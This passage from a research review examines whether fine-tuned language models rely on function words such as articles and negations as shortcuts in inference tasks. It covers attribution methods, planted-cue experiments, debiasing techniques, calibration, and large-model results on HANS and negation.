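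False alarms are a more direct concern for claims about function words. Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a measure on which two identical images score 1. Integrated gradients scored 0.79 for dog-breed models that relied on the tag and 0.77 for models that hardly responded to it. On the X-rays, the corresponding scores were 0.67 and 0.46. So the method tended to highlight the tag whether or not the model used it.

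If this also happens with text, "the" could score high even in a model that doesn't use it. Comparing the model with one that cannot have learned the suspected cue would help. For example, Talman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI without any determiners. If "the" scored as high in that model as in an ordinary one, its score could not be evidence that the ordinary model learned to link articles with labels during fine-tuning.

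The study's pessimism about unsuspected cues is open to dispute. On images without the tag, the integrated gradients maps from models that used the tag and models that did not had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the study's scale. The maps therefore differed, even if a user would not have known why. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations from the two kinds of model and argues that some methods may reveal unknown cues.

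### Tracing an answer to training examples

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, argue that scores for individual words are unsuited in principle to inference, because the label depends on how words interact and such scores cannot express this. In one of their examples, the premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager". The entailment depends on "was" and "by" together with the order of the nouns. Scores for pairs of words, like those used for sentence encoders, would partly meet the objection, but a pair is not enough for this example.

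They instead look for the training examples that contributed most to a prediction. An influence function estimates how the model's confidence would change if one training example had less weight, without retraining the model:

influence(z, x) = ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and x is the test pair. ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. For x, the loss is computed using the label the model predicted. H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how the parameters would readjust. A positive score means that removing z should make the model less confident in its answer.

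The formula is exact only for simpler models than BERT, so Han and colleagues checked its estimates by retraining. They trained BERT-base, with its first eight layers frozen, on 10,000 MultiNLI examples and merged contradiction and neutral into one label. Removing the 10 percent of examples with the highest influence on a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 11.6 points on average, while removing a random 10 percent changed it by 0.1 points. The estimates therefore identify groups of examples that affect a prediction. Scoring all 10,000 examples for a single test pair took about ten minutes.

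Next, they compared influence with word scores from gradient times input. In film reviews, training examples that contained the test sentence's highest-scoring word tended to have more influence on the prediction. In inference, such examples tended to have less. They also deleted single words from the test pair and checked what share of the most influential 0.1 percent of training examples remained in that group. In inference, 46 percent remained after they deleted the word with the most positive score, and 33 percent after they deleted the word with the most negative score. They had expected deleting the most positive word to change the group more, as it did in film reviews.

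Han and colleagues conclude that word scores and influence can give very different results on inference. Part of the disagreement may come from gradient times input, which had a precision of only 0.29 to 0.59 on BERT in the planted-token tests. But this method agreed with influence on film reviews, so the task probably matters too.

They also used influence to study negation, in one of the few such tests that involve both sentence pairs and function words. They started with a sample of 30 pairs from HANS, where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They took the entailed pairs and negated the hypotheses, changing "The lawyers saw the professor", for example, to "The lawyers did not see the professor". For each pair, they fitted a curve relating the training examples' influence scores to a feature such as word overlap. A positive coefficient means that the feature is more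 common among the most influential examples, whether these support or oppose the prediction. The table gives the average coefficients, multiplied by 1,000.

| Hypothesis | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| Negated | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Once the hypothesis contained "not", negated training examples became more influential and word overlap mattered much less. Han and colleagues describe this as a competition between two artifacts, but they acknowledge that finding an artifact among the influential examples does not prove that the model exploited it. The negated hypothesis does contradict the premise, and a model that understood "not" would presumably also draw on training examples with negation. This test has no known correct answer, unlike a test with a planted cue.

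Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, combine the two approaches by highlighting words within the influential training examples. They tested this on film reviews containing a numerical rating, such as "6/10". Replacing each rating with its opposite on the scale changed 34 percent of BERT's predictions, so the model did use the ratings. Plain gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words in 64 percent of reviews, integrated gradients in 78 percent and the best combined method in 99 percent. Some other combinations did worse than integrated gradients alone.

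For inference, the same study looks for word overlap. So does *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024), a later comparison that uses MultiNLI and HANS. Neither inference test singles out function words. The closest case is in film reviews, where Pezeshkpour and colleagues also planted pronouns, first names and adjectives, according to *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025).

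### Following a cue through the network

Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews and traced how GPT-2 used them. The "good" actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews, and the "bad" actor's name only in negative ones. With planted names in 0.3 percent of the reviews, the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1 to 54.3 percent, and the "good" actor's name lowered it on negative reviews from 69.9 to 33.4 percent. At 1 percent, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading name.

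They also weakened the link between name and label, which makes their experiment more relevant to ordinary words than the quotation mark was. When a name appeared in 0.1 percent of the reviews and only 80 percent of these had the matching label, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points. But 80 percent is far above the 50 percent expected by chance with two labels, whereas the link between an article such as "the" and an inference label is often only a few points above chance.

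To find where the model processed the names, they replaced selected internal values with those from a run with a neutral name. A few attention heads in the last layers made most of the difference. This led to head-based token attribution (HTA), which scores the token at position i as:

HTA(i) = Σ A(i) × LD(i)

The sum runs over the heads that most strongly favour one label over the other. A(i) is the head's attention weight on position i from the position where the model gives its answer. LD(i) measures how much the information the head would take from position i favours one label. A token thus scores high only if the head attends to it and its vector contains information about the label. Attention weights alone do not show whether the second condition holds.

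HTA and LIME distinguished planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. HTA also left a wider gap than LIME between the scores for planted and random names, and it needed one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Switching off the heads that HTA identified reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. This result is stronger evidence than a ranking because it shows that the heads helped cause the errors.

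The method reads vectors from late layers, where a full stop may have collected information from the rest of the sentence. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the full stop could then look like the most important token. The same could happen with an article or preposition. They tested the method only on names in single texts.

### Following a cue through training

Attribution studies usually report scores for the finished model only. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, a preprint from January, tracks them from one epoch to the next. He ranks the words of 500 fixed examples by gradient times input after each epoch and measures how much the rankings change:

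drift(t) = average of [1 − ρ(scores after epoch t, scores after epoch t − 1)]

Here ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 when the order of the words stays the same. The reasoning stabilization point is the first epoch at which the drift, averaged over a short window, is no higher than the median drift of the whole run. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs with a window of two. They were trained on film reviews and on QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run.

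That uniform result follows largely from the definition. Five epochs give four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5. If they fall steadily, say 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the median is the average of the middle two, 0.4. The window that starts at epoch 3 contains those two values, so its average just meets the threshold. The window that starts at epoch 2 averages 0.65, which is too high. Any steadily falling curve would give epoch 3, even if the rankings were still changing a great deal.

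Dhayalkar also planted an artificial token that matched the label in 80 percent of the training examples. The token's share of total attribution peaked near epoch 3. He concludes that attribution can reveal a shortcut while validation accuracy stays high. But DistilBERT's best accuracy on QNLI fell from 88.9 percent without the planted tokens to 84.6 percent with them, so lower accuracy on clean data was also a sign of the problem. The study does not report results for examples where the token pointed to the wrong label, which would have confirmed how much the models relied on it. The QNLI experiment is one of the few planted-cue tests on sentence pairs, but its cue was again an artificial token.

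### Planting articles in sentence pairs

None of these experiments plants a function word in sentence pairs and then checks an attribution method against it.

| Study | Models | Text | Planted cue | Did the study compare attribution with confirmed use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | DistilBERT | sentence pairs | quotation mark | not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | LSTM | single texts | articles | yes |
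| Bastings and colleagues | BERT, LSTM | single texts | artificial tokens | yes |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | GPT-2 | single texts | actors' names | yes |
| Dhayalkar | DistilBERT, MiniLM | single texts, sentence pairs | artificial tokens | use not confirmed |

The missing experiment would be simple to run. A researcher could add MultiNLI pairs with random labels to the training data and change the articles in their hypotheses to "the" for entailment and "a" for the other labels. If BERT's predictions then followed the articles on new pairs with random labels, each attribution method should rank the articles near the top. Weakening the link between article and label step by step, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with names, would show how strong it must be before BERT uses it. If BERT's predictions did not depend on the articles when the link was as weak as in the original corpus, the articles'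 high attribution scores there would need another explanation.

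## Whether reliance on function words hurts performance on new data

A shortcut goes unnoticed while it still predicts the label, so researchers use test sets in which a suspected cue no longer predicts the label. Fine-tuned models lose accuracy on these sets, but few of the results isolate the effect of function words.

### What the test sets change

Much of the evidence comes from HANS, the MultiNLI hard set and two symmetric versions of FEVER.

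| Test set | Content | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI hard set | pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong | any cue in the hypothesis, whether a function or a content word |
| HANS | 30,000 synthetic pairs | the link between word overlap and entailment |
| Symmetric FEVER, versions 1 and 2 | 712 claims with evidence in each | cue words, which occur with both supported and refuted claims |

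The hard set probably contains many entailed hypotheses with "not", and also neutral hypotheses with "sleeping", since a hypothesis-only classifier would tend to get both wrong. A low score on it therefore does not show which kind of word misled the model. The symmetric sets come closer to testing function words because, as Román Jaimes notes, earlier work found that negative phrases such as "did not" are strong label cues in FEVER. But these sets neutralise content-word cues too.

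HANS tests something else. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each of HANS's three patterns, and in all three examples the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Pattern | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The actor was encouraged by the lawyer. | The actor encouraged the lawyer. |
| Subsequence | The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists. | The senators contacted the artists. |
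| Constituent | Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited. | The student waited. |

A model that answers "entailment" here has given too little weight to "was" and "by", "in front of" or "unless". A higher HANS score may therefore mean that a model uses function words more. Du and colleagues acknowledge that HANS mainly tests word overlap, but report that models that rely less on individual cue words also improve on it.

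A test set from a different source can also fail to reveal shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked models that find the answer to a question in a text. They ranked them by accuracy on five out-of-distribution datasets, and separately by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question. They measured reliance by comparing a model's accuracy on questions that the shortcut can solve with its accuracy on the rest.

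On three of the datasets, the two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.75. The tau was 0.25 on SearchQA and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, compared with 0.70 on ordinary validation data from the models' own training source. One likely reason is that datasets share shortcuts. When SQuAD's shortcuts did not apply, a RoBERTa model trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy as one trained on SQuAD.

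Štefánik and colleagues did not test inference, partly because the only documented inference shortcuts they knew of were the three in HANS. But SNLI and MultiNLI probably share shortcuts too, because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both by the same procedure. A model could learn from SNLI that "nobody" signals contradiction, and the same rule could still work well on MultiNLI. The drop in accuracy between the two corpora is therefore a poor measure of how much such cues matter.

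### Softer targets for suspect examples

Du and colleagues designed LTGR to make models less dependent on shortcuts. They first train a model in the usual way, as a teacher, and give each training example a shortcut score b between 0 and 1. The score combines the attribution results with a measure of how early the model learned the example. They then soften the teacher's probabilities:

s(label) = p(label)^(1 − b) / Σ p(k)^(1 − b)

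The sum runs over all the labels k. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each. With b = 0, these values stay the same. With b = 0.5, they become 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11, and with b = 1, each label gets one third.

A second model of the same design, the student, learns from a mixture of 20 percent true label and 80 percent softened probabilities. Even with b = 1, its target is 0.47 for the correct label and 0.27 for each of the others, so it still learns the right answer, but with less confidence. LTGR works on whole examples and doesn't identify words to ignore, so it softens the target equally whether "no" was a misleading cue or the correct reason for a contradiction.

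The next table shows the accuracy of BERT-base in percent. The figures for the ordinary model and the full method are averages over three runs. In the random control, Du and colleagues shuffled the scores among the training examples. Two other versions each used only one component of the score.

| Training | MultiNLI | Hard set | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| LTGR, shuffled scores | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |
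| LTGR, high-LMI words only | 84.28 | 76.56 | 57.12 |
| LTGR, early learning only | 84.35 | 76.51 | 56.39 |
| LTGR, full score | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |

On HANS, LTGR gained 5.86 points, and the shuffled version gained 3.11. The shortcut scores therefore account for 2.75 points, or 47 percent of the gain. The other 53 percent came from softening the targets of arbitrary examples, possibly because BERT predicts "entailment" for most HANS pairs and a less confident model does so less often.

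The hard set shows the opposite pattern. Softening lowered performance by 1.72 points with shuffled scores but raised it by 1.74 with the real scores, a difference of 3.46 points. The whole gain therefore comes from choosing the right examples, which also makes up for the harm that softening does by itself. This is good evidence that the scores identify examples with misleading cues in the hypothesis.

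It is weaker evidence that those cues are function words. The component based on high-LMI words is the one that reflects their presence, but adding it to the early-learning component raised accuracy by only 0.61 points on the hard set and 1.64 on HANS. The high-LMI words also include negations and some content words, so articles and auxiliaries can account for only part of these small gains.

The HANS result also depends heavily on the baseline. Even with LTGR, the BERT with an added LSTM scored below the 62.4 percent of an ordinary BERT-base. LTGR may have recovered only part of the performance lost by adding the LSTM.

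Other methods brought similar improvements. One, product of experts, uses a separate model that learns only from the suspected bias, while the main model learns what that model cannot predict. It reached 77.08 percent on the hard set and 58.57 percent on HANS, but its MultiNLI accuracy fell to 82.19 percent. LTGR's main advantage is that it kept its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

On the symmetric FEVER sets, LTGR raised BERT's accuracy from 54.01 to 57.88 percent in version 1 and from 62.40 to 65.03 percent in version 2. With LTGR, BERT still scored over 27 points higher on ordinary FEVER examples, at 85.46 percent, than on version 1. Cues in the claims may cause much of that gap, but the symmetric examples could also be harder in other ways, and Du and colleagues report no shuffled control for FEVER.

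### Reweighting words and rewriting premises

Another approach is to give examples with suspicious words less weight in training. This is what Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, did. In their analysis of question matching, they called a word biased if it occurred at least three times and at least 80 percent of its occurrences came with the same label. Each example containing a biased word then gets the weight:

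w = 1 − β × (b − b_min) / (b_max − b_min)

Here b is based on how frequent the example's biased words are and how strongly they predict a label, and β sets the largest possible reduction. When a biased word and word overlap predict different labels, the method uses only the least biased word in the example.

The threshold excludes words like "the", because each label accounts for close to a third of the pairs that contain them in an inference corpus. *Less Learn Shortcut* found biased words in 4.84 percent of SNLI training pairs but in only 993 of the 392,702 pairs in MultiNLI. For BERT trained on SNLI, its method raised accuracy on HANS from 57.71 to 59.33 percent and left SNLI accuracy almost unchanged at 90.82 percent. For BERT trained on MultiNLI, it raised HANS accuracy only from 52.01 to 52.24 percent.

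A competing method that uses no word list did better for BERT trained on SNLI. It trained the model again on examples it had learned and then forgotten, which raised HANS accuracy to 61.51 percent. Some of the benefit of these methods may therefore come from emphasizing difficult examples in training, regardless of why they are difficult.

*Less Learn Shortcut* is also one of the few sources of evidence on a similarity task. In a Chinese corpus of question pairs, 41 percent of the training pairs contained a biased word. Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on DuQM, a deliberately difficult test set, from 67.99 to 69.20 percent. The models also tended to give the label associated with a biased word more often when that word received the highest attribution score. But the paper's two example words mean "handy" and "float", which are both content words.

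Román Jaimes took SNLI examples that contained one of the word pairs most closely linked to a label. He had a language model edit each premise so that the suspicious wording remained but the same hypothesis needed a different label. For example, "The boys are outside" became a contradiction when the premise placed two boys on a trampoline inside. He kept only the edits that two language models both approved.

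He then fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a compact model related to BERT, for three more epochs. Each epoch used 14,631 original pairs, an edited version of each, and a new sample of 29,262 other SNLI pairs, which kept the model from forgetting the original task. Consistency is the share of cases in which a model labels both the original pair and its edited version correctly. All scores in the table are percentages.

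| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on original and edited pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Only original and edited pairs | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| With fresh SNLI pairs | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The ordinary model's 81.6 percent accuracy and 63.5 percent consistency imply that it labelled exactly one of the two versions correctly in about 36 percent of cases and neither in about 0.3 percent. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would be expected to get both wrong in roughly 3 percent of cases. The lower figure is consistent with a model that often gives both versions the same answer because the hypothesis has not changed. After the new training, the model labelled exactly one correctly in about 19 percent of cases.

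However, the same procedure produced the training pairs and the 468 test cases. Some of the gain may come from learning how the language model edits premises, or from learning the rule that anything a caption leaves out is absent from the scene. Results on HANS or the hard set would have helped rule this out. Most of the targeted word pairs, such as "is sleeping", "a cat" and "an animal", also owe their effect to the content word. The list also includes "nobody is" and "no one", but there are no separate results for them.

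### A search for harmful patterns

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, looked for individual words that hurt performance on new data. They ran RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, on a sample of 1,000 examples. In each example, they masked tokens one at a time, starting with the lowest integrated-gradients score, until the model's answer changed. The tokens still visible just before the change form a candidate pattern, such as "never" for contradiction.

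They checked each pattern on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators tried to mislead a model. A pattern counts as a shortcut if the model's answer is usually correct on MultiNLI, and if, on ANLI pairs containing the pattern, the model gives the same answer more than half the time and has a lower F1 score than on ANLI as a whole. The table shows the four inference patterns they list, all of which occur in the hypothesis.

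| Pattern | Answer | Correct when given on MultiNLI | Share of ANLI pairs with this answer | Change in F1 on ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | contradiction | 99.3% | 80.3% | −9.0 |
| soon | neutral | 100.0% | 64.1% | −6.5 |
| is, always | neutral | 96.6% | 60.8% | −5.2 |
| not | contradiction | 94.5% | 55.0% | −55.6 |

This is the most direct evidence that particular function words, in this case negations, are associated with errors on new data. "Soon" is a content word, and "is" appears only with "always". None of the four patterns contains an article or a pronoun, but Haraguchi and colleagues selected these four from a longer list.

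The drop for "not" is so large that it may be a misprint. RoBERTa's F1 on ANLI as a whole was 77.8, so a fall of 55.6 points would leave about 22, which is worse than guessing among three labels. The drop of 9 points for "never" is more plausible, but it doesn't prove that the model reacted to "never" alone, since negated sentences may be harder to judge. Replacing "never" with another word in the same pairs would have separated the two explanations.

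The counts also help explain why *Less Learn Shortcut* had so little effect on MultiNLI. "Never" appears in 1,515 MultiNLI hypotheses, which is more than the total number of pairs in which the method found any biased word. The method therefore cannot have treated "never" as biased, and its small gain is almost no evidence about negation.

### Shortcuts and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. Shortcuts can make confidence misleading, because a model can remain just as confident when a cue that was reliable in training fails.

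The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (group size / all predictions) × |accuracy − confidence|

For example, a model might make 60 predictions with 90 percent confidence, of which 80 percent are right, and 40 with 60 percent confidence, of which 65 percent are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

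Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, compared this error with reliance on shortcuts in BERT, RoBERTa and three related models. Adapting Du and colleagues' procedure, they counted a prediction as shortcut-based when some of the three words with the highest attribution scores were also in the top 5 percent by LMI for the predicted label. They called the prediction lexicon-cued if at least one of those overlapping words was a content word, and grammar-cued if all were function words or punctuation.

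Grammar-cued predictions were more common when the models classified tweets for irony or hate speech, while lexicon-cued predictions were more common for news topics, film reviews and question types. One model mislabelled "What do bats eat ?" as asking for a description instead of an entity, which Bihani and Rayz attribute to shortcut words.

They conclude that models with a lower calibration error tend to rely more on shortcuts. Their results support this only on some tasks. BERT had the most shortcut-based predictions and the lowest or joint lowest calibration error on grammaticality judgments, hate speech and film reviews. On question types, it also had the most shortcut-based predictions (97.4 percent), but its calibration error was by far the highest, at 0.39.

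The calibration errors on tasks with two labels are also hard to interpret. On film reviews, DeBERTa had an F1 score of about 95 and an ECE of 0.47. With only two labels, a model is always at least 50 percent confident in its answer, so DeBERTa could only reach that ECE by being barely confident when right and very confident when wrong. More likely, the calculation used the probability of one fixed label instead of the label the model chose, which would give confident, accurate models a high error. This mistake could affect the three tasks that best support the conclusion, since they all have two labels.

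The shortcut rates range from 51 to 97 percent but, like those of Du and colleagues, have no chance rate for comparison. Bihani and Rayz also tested only single texts and did not measure whether grammar-cued predictions fail more often on new data. It is therefore still unknown whether reliance on function words is linked to calibration in inference and similarity tasks.

### Larger and newer models

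Larger models can do much better on HANS after the same fine-tuning. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, RoBERTa-large trained on SNLI scored 74.31 percent, compared with 57.71 percent for BERT-base. Reweighting raised RoBERTa-large's score by only 0.57 points. RoBERTa-large differs from BERT-base in both pretraining and size, so either could explain its higher score.

Yuan and colleagues prompted large language models for the label without fine-tuning them. Their standard set has 3,000 MultiNLI pairs. In one altered version, they added a clause such as "and green is not red" to the end of the hypothesis, which should leave the label unchanged. In another, they repeated a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at the beginning or end of one of the sentences. This version is a rough control because it adds irrelevant text without negation. The table gives accuracy in percent without solved examples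 in the prompt. The last three columns cover only HANS pairs without entailment.

| Model | Standard | Added negation | Added text without negation | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.5 | 59.7 | 63.7 | 96.8 | 39.9 | 11.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
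| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 39.8 | 43.3 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |

Added negation lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 31.3 points, but irrelevant text without negation also lowered it by 18.2, so only the difference of 13.1 points can fairly be attributed to negation. For the other five models, the two drops differed by 1.5 to 4.0 points, so most of their loss may come from distraction. The true effect of negation could be larger, because the irrelevant text was repeated five times and was probably more distracting than the one short negated clause.

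GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often when the hypothesis contained the added negation, as a model relying on a shortcut would. But some of the added clauses, such as "and history never change", are not strictly true by definition. A careful reader might not call such a hypothesis entailed, so some of the apparent errors could be defensible.

GPT-4's loss from added negation fell to 23.0 points when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and to 15.7 when the prompt also contained three solved examples with reasoning.

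On HANS, which tests whether models neglect sentence structure, Llama 3 70B labelled 83.9 percent of the entailed constituent pairs correctly but only 11.1 percent of the non-entailed ones. The average is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The model must have answered "entailment" for most of these pairs, even when a word like "unless" ruled it out. With step-by-step reasoning, its score rose to 71.6 percent on the non-entailed pairs but fell to 48.5 percent on the entailed ones.

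Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts unless they reason step by step. Llama 2 clearly showed this pattern when the prompt contained solved examples. Accuracy on the overlap pairs without entailment fell from 75.3 percent for the 7B model to 48.5 for 13B and 3.6 for 70B. Without solved examples, the three models scored within about two points of one another on the same pairs, and the 70B model did best on the constituent pairs.

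The models also had trouble with paraphrases. GPT-4 scored 73.7 percent on QQP and 64.2 percent on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning because of word order. Gemini-Pro fell from 75.9 to 47.4 percent. These drops suggest that the models rely on shared words and give too little weight to their order.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would perform. However, the open models in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) still gave negation too little weight.
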